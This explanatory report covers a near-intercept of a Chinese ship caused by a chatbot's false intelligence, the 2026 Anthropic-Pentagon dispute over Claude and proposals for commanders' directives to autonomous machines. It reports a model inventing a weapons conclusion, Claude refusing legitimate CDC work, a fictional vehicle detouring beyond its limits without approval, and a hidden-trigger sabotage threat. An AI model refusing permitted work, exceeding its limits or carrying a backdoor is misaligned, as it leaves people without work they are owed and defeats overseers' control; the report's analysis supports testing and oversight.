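Ynet describes the standard report as the kind of document that military decision-makers are used to trusting. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) likewise suggests that the familiar format made the flawed analysis look like a conventional intelligence report.

Readers had some reason for this habit before language models, when producing a report in the right format took training and effort, and people who learned the format normally learned the rules on sources too. The layout was modest evidence that somebody had done the work. A language model can produce the same layout from any text in seconds, so a commander can no longer infer much from it. The commander may not know this, especially if most reports still come from analysts who work in the old way.

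The format of an intelligence report has never guaranteed that its contents are true. In 2002, well before analysts used chatbots, American intelligence agencies issued a formal estimate that wrongly said Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The ship episode could therefore be blamed on a careless analyst. The Maritime Executive notes that companies adopting AI hold the person who delivers a product accountable for it, whatever software that person used. This is a sensible rule for assigning blame, but it does not help a commander who has to decide whether to board a ship before anyone knows the report is wrong.

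The number of people who could make the same mistake is growing. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* quotes a Pentagon memo on the AI strategy that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released in January 2026. In the memo, the Pentagon promises to give three million civilian and military personnel leading AI models, at all classification levels. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said comparable errors had happened before this one.

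### The rules on sources and confidence

American intelligence agencies have had written rules on these matters for years, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, known as Intelligence Community Directive 206, requires a numbered endnote whenever the text cites a source directly or a judgement, an estimate or a level of confidence depends on a source. The directive also provides for source descriptors and source summary statements, which let analysts describe their sources.

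Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, covers analysts' reasoning. They must state how confident they are in a judgement, explain why and identify the sources of uncertainty, according to the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence officers. The attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate on Iraq had prompted Congress to demand similar standards in 2004. ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* dates the standards to 2007 and their latest approval to June 2023. An amendment to ODNI's directive requires agency heads to ensure that analysts receive annual training in the standards.

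Directive 206, which was written before chatbots and does not mention AI, could have exposed the error if the analyst had followed it. The sentence about nuclear components would have needed an endnote, so the analyst would have had to look for the intercept or web page that supported it. The analyst would then either have given readers a source to check or discovered that there was nothing to cite.

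It might not have done so. Chatbots can write endnotes too, and a superscript number looks the same whether or not the document behind it supports the sentence, so somebody has to open the document to check. Even an endnote to a genuine intercept would not show readers that a model, rather than a human analyst, had inferred a weapons programme from it. The National Intelligence University reports that agencies have also struggled with the requirement to state a level of confidence, because Directive 203 did not define the levels, so analysts and agencies use the term inconsistently. An analyst who trusted the chatbot could have written "high confidence" in good faith.

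It is also unclear whether the directives applied to this report. They cover the intelligence community's analytic products, and the public accounts do not establish whether a report by an analyst at a military command counted as one.

Rules made with newer sources in mind are less uniform. ODNI has issued another standard, ICS 206-01, on citing publicly available material, which the chatbot partly drew on. In GovCIO Media & Research's *IC Adopts New Standards for Open-Source Intelligence*, an ODNI official called it the first of several updates. The Pentagon's principles for responsible AI require military systems to be traceable. But according to Schuler, CNN found that military and intelligence organisations use different systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what AI generates. One office might therefore require a label on AI-written text while another does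 not. A commander who sees no label then cannot tell whether a person did the analysis or the report came from an office that does not use labels.

### A header that keeps the trail

A short header could have carried the missing information along with the report. In this invented example, the ship, the cargo and the reference numbers are all fictional:

> The cargo ship Blue Heron may be carrying parts for uranium centrifuges. Confidence is low because this judgement depends on one manifest entry for goods that also have ordinary industrial uses. A language model (name, version, time of query) drew the conclusion, and no analyst has confirmed it. The evidence is line 14 of an intercepted manifest (reference 0417), which reads "steel tubes, 300 pieces", and a trade website that lists centrifuges among the uses of steel tubes. Neither source mentions a nuclear programme. Nobody has checked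 the grade or size of the tubes, or who is buying them. A language model also arranged and worded this report. File 0417-B holds the question, the model's answer and the documents it retrieved.

A commander who read this would probably ask someone to find out about the tubes before sending an armed party. The evidence line is more useful than the confidence line because someone else can check line 14 of the manifest, whereas "low" is only the analyst's opinion.

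The chatbot's operator should have its software copy the model's version, the time of the query and the list of retrieved documents from a log into the report's header, because a hurried analyst might leave them out and a language model asked to write the header might invent a reference. The header also needs to show whether AI drew a conclusion or only tidied the wording. If every report that has been through a formatting tool carries the same general warning about AI, commanders will soon stop reading the warning.

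None of this replaces checking the claim. The header would have shown the commanders that no analyst had confirmed it, but one of them would still have had to act on that information.

### What outsiders can establish

The public evidence for the episode is thin, because CNN's sources are anonymous and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether officials proved the nuclear claim false or only found that nothing supported it. One source called the report "entirely false" and said that it "almost started a war". The second remark is that person's estimate of how China would have reacted. CNN wrote more cautiously that an operation against a Chinese vessel could have risked spiralling into armed conflict.

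According to Schuler, CNN asked the Pentagon and the command in Hawaii about the episode, and neither answered. The Pentagon did make a statement on the day the story appeared. Europa Press' *EEUU defiende su "verificación rigurosa" de Inteligencia* (2026) reports that the department said it was committed to "rigorous verification" and to integrating new technologies responsibly. The Spanish agency led with this defence of procedure, which it would be unlikely to do if the Pentagon had flatly denied the story. Other outlets' accounts over the next three days rely on CNN and add no witnesses.

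Of the missing facts, the chatbot's identity would be the most useful to other operators. They could check whether they were using the same system, and its developer could look for the cause. Learning that it was a government system would not be very reassuring in itself. According to Ynet, a former senior official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily fundamentally different from commercial ones.

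The story appeared six days before China's president, Xi Jinping, was due in Washington for talks that were expected to include AI. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in China's state-run Global Times, collected reactions from analysts, not the government. Shen Yi of Fudan University argued that the two countries could set up ways to stop technical failures from becoming security crises without sharing algorithms, military models or sensitive data. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, recommended the long-standing practice of checking information against several sources.

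Details also changed as news outlets retold the story. The Jerusalem Post reported that a Special Operations Command analyst discovered that AI had generated the report, whereas CNN reported that officials discovered it. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) has a summary line stating that the analyst, not the chatbot, misidentified the cargo. Ynet attributes the details about the boarding party and the aircraft to all four sources, but CNN attributed each detail to two people. Feng attributes the phrase "entirely false" to CNN's sources, but only one of them used it.

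## Claude at the Pentagon, 2026: a dispute over limits, reliability and who can see the model's use

The American company Anthropic and the Pentagon spent much of 2026 in court over Anthropic's large language model, Claude. The case produced sworn statements about what a developer can see and change once its model is running on a classified network. The public therefore knows much more about Claude than about the publicly unidentified chatbot that got the Chinese ship's cargo wrong.

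### From the company to the classified network

Claude is a general-purpose model, and American intelligence and defence agencies have used it since 2024. In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the company expected agencies to use them for intelligence analysis, threat assessment, operational support and strategic planning.

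The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of how these models reach the military. Anthropic trains a model and supplies it to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor, a company that deals directly with the government. The Pentagon and the companies that run its cloud servers test the model before anyone may use it in operations. An integrator can then connect it to other software, as Palantir did with its Maven targeting platform. An officer using that software may never deal with Anthropic.

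The ordinary commercial version of Claude has three safeguards. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs software that detects harmful activity and sometimes intervenes, and requires customers to accept a usage policy that sets out what they may do with the model. Claude Gov has a reduced version of the detection software, which gives each request a risk score but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The usage policy is purely a contract. Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing it and cannot directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

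None of this troubled the Pentagon at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

### Two limits and a deadline

By January 2026, Anthropic's policy for military users allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials told Anthropic to remove every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

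Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, spent the winter exchanging emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He added that many other vendors had never raised them. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree.

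Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei (2026) refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He pointed out that the first threat implied that Claude was a danger to security and the second that it was essential to security.

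President Trump responded the next afternoon with a social media post ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and giving the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the law covered only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. The government later conceded in court that Hegseth's wider ban had no basis in statute.

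The formal determination followed on 3 March. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received notice of it, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." By 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer had ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Fortune (2026) reported on 7 March that the military was still using Claude in the war with Iran.

### One company, two laws

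The Pentagon had used two laws at once, and each had to go before a different court. Anthropic filed both cases on 9 March.

| | Section 3252 (defence procurement) | Section 4713 (2018 supply chain law) |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person", as the majority read it |
| What that party might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add a function or otherwise subvert it | Also "manipulate" a product |
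| Court | Federal district court in Northern California | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
| Early ruling | Suspended the measures, 26 March | Refused to suspend the designation, 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that officials had punished Anthropic for criticising them in public and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She read section 3252 as a law against covert sabotage, not an open argument over contract terms. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that her final order permanently blocked the measures but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude. Anthropic had never disputed that freedom, and Amodei had offered to help with a handover.

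According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under section 3252 but held that they did not control its review under the broader 2018 law. It differed from Lin's court on free speech, finding that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on regulating AI. The majority also held that a supply chain risk under the 2018 law needs no bad intentions, writing that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was meant for deceptive and subversive acts, not for a supplier that openly enforces its terms.

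On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing on 16 November. On that record, going into December the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain under the 2018 law, but the California order barred the wider punishments.

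The judges only had to decide what officials were allowed to do, and their rulings leave open much about how well Claude performs military tasks.

### What Anthropic thought Claude could not do

Amodei objected to fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets with no human involved, because current AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He wrote that without proper oversight such weapons could not exercise the judgement of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails did not yet exist. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day prove vital, and he did not object to partially autonomous ones, such as those in use in Ukraine.

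In his emails to Michael, Amodei attributed the limits to Anthropic's training and testing of the model. On 15 January he wrote that the limits came from understanding the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes", not from second-guessing the military's expertise. But his public statement contains no test results, and the District Court cites none from the emails. Outsiders cannot tell which tasks Claude failed, how often it failed them, or whether a human crew would have done better.

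The general claim is plausible. Both sides accepted in court that language models can produce responses their trainers did not want, and that the risk grows when a model acts with little supervision. Neither point shows how well Claude would perform as part of a weapon. The weapon would also have sensors, other software and rules on when to fire, which might catch some of the model's errors or add new ones. Anthropic knows its own model but lacks the Pentagon's knowledge of the weapons and the conditions in which they would operate.

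In a joint trial, the Pentagon could have supplied realistic scenarios and the proposed weapon's other parts, and Anthropic could have investigated why the model chose wrongly. Amodei wrote that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to improve reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

The limit on surveillance, unlike the one on weapons, rested mainly on concern about what the government could do with a model that worked well. A more accurate model would therefore add to Amodei's worry about surveillance, even as it eased his worry about weapons. He wrote that under current law the government can buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Anthropic's one reason about the model's own behaviour was that Claude might collect more information about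 Americans than the user intended.

The usage policy describes prohibited uses, for both weapons and surveillance, as "applications for which Claude has not been developed or is not ready". That description fits the limit on weapons but not the main argument for the limit on surveillance. A commander who reads that a use is prohibited cannot tell whether the model would do it badly or whether the company thinks nobody should do it. The commander needs to know whether the model would do it badly even if a lawyer later removes the prohibition. A more useful warning about weapons would give the model version, the trial and the result. For example, it might report (the figures here are invented) that a version attacked the wrong vehicle in 31 of 400 simulated engagements, mostly when civilian trucks were nearby.

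It would also need a date. Amodei was writing about the technology of February 2026, and Anthropic announced a new model, Mythos, less than six weeks later. Readers can set aside a warning tied to a trial once a later version passes the same trial, but they can't tell when a bare prohibition is out of date.

The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was therefore less about whether the warning on weapons was correct than about whether a company could turn it into a rule.

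### What Anthropic could see and change

The Pentagon's technical case began with a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote on 2 March. In it, he described Claude as a "black box controlled by a hostile party" and warned that Anthropic could disable the model or alter its behaviour during a military operation. He also warned of "drift", in which the model gets worse as Anthropic introduces new data.

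Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, contradicted this in a sworn declaration. He said that a deployed model does not change on its own, and that Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see the Pentagon's prompts. To update Claude, the company has to train a new model rather than patch the old one, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test the replacement before approving it.

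Ramasamy works for the company that stood to gain from this evidence. But the model runs on the Pentagon's own networks, so the Pentagon was well placed to catch a false statement, and it submitted nothing to rebut him. Instead, it changed its position. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael still thought it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. A later government filing states that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern".

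The District Court concluded that the risk assessment rested on a "core misunderstanding" of the technology, which Anthropic could easily have cleared up. The company had no opportunity to do so because it did not see the memorandum until after it had sued. The Pentagon's regulations required the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk, but the department used an assessment by Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

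A one-page access record would have exposed the mistake. The record would have listed who could read the prompts, stop the model or replace it on each network that ran Claude, and named the administrator who had checked this. The Pentagon could have compiled it without asking Anthropic anything.

It would not have answered the Pentagon's later argument. Anthropic shapes every new version through training, and according to Bot Mutiny, the appeals court considered this enough, because the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The argument is serious because an armed force that wants the latest model has to keep accepting replacements from the developer, and the Pentagon's strategy is to adopt new models within 30 days of release. But the Pentagon also decides when to install a replacement and can keep the old version running if the new one fails its tests.

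The lack of access also made it harder for Anthropic to find Claude's errors, a problem that got less attention in court. If Claude made the same mistake in a hundred intelligence summaries, Anthropic would learn of it only if the Pentagon or a contractor told the company. Because Anthropic could not check the outputs itself, it had to judge Claude's performance in war from its own tests, customers' comments and the news. Ramasamy testified that, apart from the negotiations over restrictions, government customers had only ever praised Claude's performance. That praise is encouraging, but it is a poor way to find rare errors.

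One attempt to learn more drew a complaint in Michael's memorandum, which said that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology during active operations. He later explained that an unnamed executive had made a comment to a military software vendor. Media reports that Anthropic submitted to the appeals court identify the vendor as Palantir and the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael wrote that the episode "raised material doubts" about whether Anthropic would disable its software.

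The District Court found nothing in the record to show whether the executive was asking about Claude's ability to do the job, the legality of the operation or something else. A developer that cannot see how people use its model has to ask somebody, and an armed force should want it to ask about performance. If the executive was objecting to the mission, the Pentagon had more reason to worry, although Amodei told officials before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. A written record of the question and answer would have shown what the executive meant. The contract could also have named a person to receive technical questions, so that the developer did not have to raise them informally with an integrator.

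### What officials feared about Claude's values

Anthropic trains Claude partly using a document it calls a constitution. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Anthropic, the Pentagon, and Claude's Split Personality* describes the latest version, released a few weeks before the dispute became public, as an 80-page guide meant to make the model safe, ethical, helpful, caring and wise. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael attacked the constitution on social media in late February as a scheme to impose the company's values.

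He returned to the subject on CNBC after the designation. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Claims That Anthropic’s ‘Soul’ Creates a Supply-Chain Risk* quotes his objection to policy preferences "baked into the model through its constitution, its soul, its policy preferences". He feared that such preferences could leave the military with ineffective equipment, according to Outlook Business' *Pentagon Defends US Govt’s Decision to Label Anthropic as ‘Supply Chain Risk’*. In a podcast, he also raised the possibility that a rogue developer could "poison the model".

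Michael was describing two dangers. A model might refuse a lawful military request, or carry it out with less than full effort, because of values its developer had published. The developer might also secretly train the model to fail. Testers can look for refusals fairly easily, but sabotage is much harder to find.

In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem. The government cited the incident repeatedly in court. It is fair evidence that a general-purpose model can refuse legitimate official work, but weak evidence about Claude Gov, which the CDC was not using.

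Testers could estimate how often Claude Gov refuses or evades requests by collecting several thousand of the kinds officers make, having officers reword each one in different ways, and counting the refusals and evasive answers. A small test could miss rare refusals. If a model refuses each request independently with probability *p*, the chance of seeing no refusal in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent and *n* at 300, that chance is about 5 per cent. So 300 trials without a refusal would support a claim that the model refuses fewer than about one request in 100. A claim of fewer than one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a refusal.

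The testers could then put the same requests to rival models and to each new version of Claude, to see whether Claude refused more than its competitors and whether Anthropic had changed Claude's behaviour between versions. Much of what this required already existed. According to Ramasamy's declaration, evaluators working for the Pentagon and its cloud providers gave each model prompts that mimicked real applications and compared its behaviour with baselines and human answers. Michael's memorandum was the entire official rationale, but the court found no discussion in the record of this testing or of why it might fall short. If the evaluators had counted refusals, the count would have been far better evidence of how Claude responds to military requests than the constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

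A saboteur could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase or situation arose, and a test of several thousand ordinary requests might never include that trigger. Judge Lin noted that the Pentagon had offered no evidence that its tests would miss vulnerabilities, and that it did not claim its audit of Anthropic's technology had found anything malicious. These points give good reason to doubt that officials had grounds for suspicion, but they do not prove that the tests could find a well-hidden trigger.

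This danger is not unique to Claude, however. The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticises the AI industry, makes a similar point about Claude's constitution, which he regards as a set of built-in guardrails like those OpenAI builds in another way. The remaining issue was whether the Pentagon could trust the company, and its officials' conduct is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. They kept using Claude during a war, and after the designation other parts of the government discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

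The appeals court accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and avoid a "granular inquiry into every possible use" of Claude by each contractor. That may be sound law for an official acting quickly, but testers can estimate how often a model refuses common requests without studying every possible use.

### Who should set the limits

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". In support, Michael cited a 4 December meeting where, he said, Anthropic's leaders stated that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get permission for an exception to one of its limits. Michael took this as a demand for a role in approving operations. The District Court treated it as an offer of flexibility and found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other part in the chain of decisions.

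Both readings are understandable. Anthropic may well have thought an emergency exception was a concession. An officer with minutes to act would see it as an obstacle to have to call a company in San Francisco whose staff might not be cleared to hear the details. The Pentagon also has a broader argument that does not depend on that meeting. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful uses of a system the military depends on. Commanders plan around the tools they expect to have. If the meaning of "mass surveillance" or "autonomous" is in doubt, they may not know until late in the planning whether they can use one.

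Calling this a veto still overstates it, because Anthropic could not see a breach of its policy as it happened or prevent one. It could object afterwards or decline to renew the contract.

Anthropic replied that a maker knows what its product cannot do. "Anthropic understands that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions," Amodei wrote, but he would not knowingly supply a product that endangered soldiers and civilians. The argument is convincing on weapons if the company shows its evidence. It is less convincing on surveillance, where the main objection concerned privacy and outdated law. An AI developer may be right about those issues, but it has no special claim to settle them, and Congress could change the law for every supplier at once.

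The two positions on weapons were closer than they appeared in public. The Pentagon could have kept its right to decide while agreeing in writing not to use a named version of Claude in an autonomous weapon until that version had passed a trial designed with Anthropic. The Pentagon would then have set the limit itself, using the developer's information. It is unclear whether Anthropic would have accepted this, since the Pentagon could later have changed the rule.

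### From one supplier to eight

OpenAI, Anthropic's main American rival, announced an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February, within hours of the break. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer". In an internal memo published by the news site The Information, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about it. He was a competitor who had just lost a customer, so his claims need independent support. The District Court's order quotes the memo but does not describe how the layer works.

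On 1 May the Pentagon cleared seven more suppliers of leading AI models for its most highly classified networks, which until then had only one, according to Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*. Hegseth's January order covers every contract for AI services, so the seven new suppliers presumably accepted "any lawful use" or something close to it.

The expansion eases one of the Pentagon's worries, because the military can turn to another model if a supplier withdraws or an update goes wrong. Integrators may still need time to adapt their software, and operators will have to learn how the new model behaves and what errors it makes.

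A clause that permits all lawful uses does not show what any of the models can do reliably, since it is lawful to ask a model a question that it usually gets wrong. Kane and Chaudhry cite a benchmark on which leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions. The test dates from spring 2025 and newer models may do much better, but the wide range is a reason to measure each model separately.

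Ramasamy's evidence also does not apply to the other seven companies, because he described only Anthropic's arrangements. Another developer might run its model on servers it can reach or keep staff on site. If OpenAI's safety layer screens requests during use, someone has to maintain it and decide what it blocks. OpenAI might then have more influence over daily use than Anthropic had, even under a contract with fewer prohibitions. The Pentagon would need an access record for each supplier to know how much influence each one has.

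Every developer decides during training what its model should refuse to do, whether or not it publishes a constitution, so the Pentagon now has eight sets of possible refusals to test. Kane and Chaudhry report that it has not expanded its evaluation infrastructure, staff or legal capacity to match.

The new suppliers also have a reason to keep quiet about limits. In her dissent Judge Henderson warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies told the California court that the measures would chill debate among the people who best understand the technology. According to Hegseth, many other vendors had never raised Anthropic's concerns. Some may have tested their models for autonomous weapons and found no problem. Others may not have tested them, or may have decided not to mention the results,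 and a commander could tell which only from the test records.

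## Advance control directives: a proposal for writing down a commander's intent

Anthropic expressed what it wanted from Claude through training and a usage policy, and both applied to the Pentagon's work in general. A commander has the narrower task of telling one system what one operation is for. Armies have long had a way to do this with people. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a written equivalent for machines, called the advance control directive.

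### How intent reaches a person

Under mission command, which the U.S. Army describes in its 2019 manual ADP 6-0, officers specify the result they want and leave the means to their subordinates. The commander personally writes a statement of the operation's purpose and end state, meaning the conditions that should exist when the operation is over. The statement should be no longer than a brief paragraph, and soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it. It also sets the limits within which they may act on their own initiative. The accompanying orders assign tasks but should never repeat what the force already commonly understands.

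Subordinates then explain the order back to the commander. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), who include researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, describe two kinds of meeting for this. In a confirmation brief, subordinates restate the mission and the intent and outline their plans. In a back brief, they go through those plans in detail, including routes, timings and risks. According to training material from Marine Corps University, a confirmation brief also helps the commander and staff find gaps in the plan.

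ADP 6-0 includes an example from the American Civil War. In April 1864 Ulysses S. Grant wrote to William Sherman, telling him to break up Joseph Johnston's army and leaving him to decide how. Sherman's reply, dated six days later, contained a plan and the purpose as he understood it, which was to "Knock Joe" and keep Johnston too busy to send troops against Grant. If Sherman had proposed to seize a city and let Johnston slip away, Grant would have seen the misunderstanding before the campaign began.

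When the plan no longer fits events, subordinates should call the commander if there is time. If they cannot reach the commander, they must depart from their orders. If they are unsure whether to call or to act on a brief opportunity, the Army wants them to act, provided they stay within the commander's intent. It can take that risk partly because its officers have had the same schooling. The commander remains responsible for what subordinates do.

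### What a machine lacks

An officer watching a road doesn't need to be told to let ambulances pass. A machine lacks an officer's training, so somebody has to write down much of what the Army tells commanders to leave out. A language model's training data will include plenty about ambulances, but the model may not give them the same weight an officer would.

The commander also cannot assume that a machine will request clarification when an order is unclear. Software does so only if it has a built-in trigger, such as a low confidence score, and unfamiliar input may not set off that trigger. This makes the Army's preference for action dangerous, because software that has misinterpreted an order may carry it out without registering low confidence.

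The reply is also weaker evidence, because a language model can restate an order very well while a separate program steers the vehicle using a list of settings. The commander then learns how well the model paraphrases, but not how the vehicle will behave.

### What a directive would contain

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, borrowed the idea from medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have used advance care directives to refuse treatments such as tube feeding in case they later become unable to decide. Commanders would write similar directives for periods when nobody can usefully intervene. A cyber defence may act too fast for people to follow, an undersea patrol may be too slow to hold anyone's attention, and a swarm may have too many machines to watch. Devitt argues that if an autonomous weapon is justified, a directive should set out the justification, but does not argue that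 any particular weapon is justified.

The proposed directive has nine items. The commander would describe the machine, the terrain and weather it can work in, and the types of mission it may carry out. The directive would also cover legal obligations, safety procedures, recovery of a damaged machine, and the records the machine must keep for later review. The remaining items are the commander's own goals, values and appetite for risk, and the division of responsibility between functions that the manufacturer designed and behaviour that the commander authorised.

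To write a directive, the commander needs to know how the machine reasons, what backups it has and what makes it stop. Commanders also need to understand probability. Devitt imagines a ground vehicle that reports 95 per cent confidence that it has found an enemy truck, when the enemy has only put out cardboard wheels to fool it. Consent also has to be informed, as in medicine, so a directive can be no better than what the developer, integrator and testers disclose. In Devitt's view, a commander who received partial information to suit somebody's agenda cannot be morally responsible for the result.

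To check the written directive, the commander and a team of lawyers, engineers and simulation experts would rehearse it by running the machine through simulated missions at a speed people can follow. They would slow down a cyber defence, for example, and speed up an undersea patrol. They would verify that the machine had received its orders and interpreted them properly, then adjust its settings. Rehearsal could replace the back brief, with the advantage that the commander sees the machine's behaviour instead of hearing a paraphrase of the orders.

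Officers would take responsibility for a deployment by signing the directive. The officer who prepares and signs it would need to know the machine intimately. A more senior commander could work from a summary but would accept ultimate responsibility. Devitt considers letting the whole planning team share responsibility, but wants specific people to answer for acts of war. If a developer hides a fault, however, the commander's consent is uninformed, and by Devitt's own argument the signature no longer determines who is responsible. The directive's entry on the manufacturer's share of responsibility would then matter a great deal, but Devitt leaves its details to each country.

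### A drone patrol near a hospital

In 2015 American forces mistakenly bombed a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. Madison and colleagues blame inadequate intelligence, poor communication and a failure to identify the target before striking. A commander today might well want a machine's orders to cover hospitals explicitly.

Suppose a supply convoy must take a road past a hospital, and a small unarmed drone will patrol the road first. The example and its numbers are invented. The commander writes, "Find anything on the road that could harm the convoy, without disturbing the hospital," but the drone's software needs more definite instructions.

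| Words in the intent | Testable condition | What drops out |
|---|---|---|
| "Find anything ... that could harm the convoy" | Send an alert within 10 seconds of detecting a person with a rifle, or a vehicle that has stood beside the road for over 15 minutes | Freshly dug earth, or a market that is empty at its busiest hour |
| "on the road" | Patrol between two map points from 6 to 7 a.m. | A side street where attackers could wait |
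| "without disturbing the hospital" | Stay at least 300 metres from the building's outline on the map | Tents the hospital put up last week, and ambulances on their way to it |
| (nothing) | If radio contact fails for 60 seconds, fly home | Whether the convoy has already set out |

One clear benefit of writing the conditions is that the commander may notice a choice they had missed. The drone might see a man with a rifle walking towards the hospital and be able to keep him in view only by crossing the 300-metre line. The sentence of intent does not rank its two aims. A human pilot would make a judgement, perhaps that the man is a guard, but with a machine the commander has to choose in advance.

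Testers can check every condition in the table against a flight log. If the drone completes 300 simulated patrols without crossing the line, they can use the arithmetic applied earlier to Claude's refusals to claim that it would cross on fewer than about one patrol in 100. But if the simulator uses the same old map as the drone, the drone could pass all 300 trials and still hover over the tents on a real patrol. A human pilot who saw beds in the tents would keep away without a new order.

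Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) point out in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that a goal in ordinary language is less specific than the property testers have to prove. In this case, the testers have proved a property of the drone's distance, which doesn't show whether the drone would disturb patients. They could get closer to testing for disturbance by asking a medical officer to watch the rehearsals, mark every moment that would disturb patients, and compare those marks with the drone's log.

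### Two proposals from 2026

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) adopts Devitt's term but gives the machine more freedom. The machine would receive the commander's intent much as a junior officer does and work out the means itself. In the paper's fictional example, a robot vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander gives the mission aloud, picks one of three routes the vehicle offers and puts concealment ahead of speed. If leaving the route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. It gives a back brief and sets off. A fallen tree then blocks the route, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through at first, but it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once the message arrives.

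A human driver who did this would be following Army doctrine, but under Devitt's directive a machine could not depart from the actions its commander had authorised. Hepworth and colleagues describe the vehicle as relaxing its limits to serve the larger intent. This is worrying because, as Richard and colleagues note, when software changes its priorities, a sensible response to new information and a misreading of the commander's intent can look identical from outside. An enemy could also jam the radio to push the vehicle into its least restricted mode. The commander could have avoided the problem by adding one line to the directive, allowing detours of up to 10 per cent if no reply came within a minute.

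Hepworth and colleagues also revise a 2020 assessment by R. J. Bunker of how far the principles of mission command apply to machines. They change the rating for four principles, including intent and orders, from "yes and no" to "yes". They base this on recent progress in AI, a review of the literature and the story, in which they chose to have the vehicle succeed. They concede that researchers have neither measured nor defined a machine's understanding. They aim to shape a machine's choices without predicting its actions, so a commander and a developer could accept the scheme and still expect different behaviour from the same vehicle.

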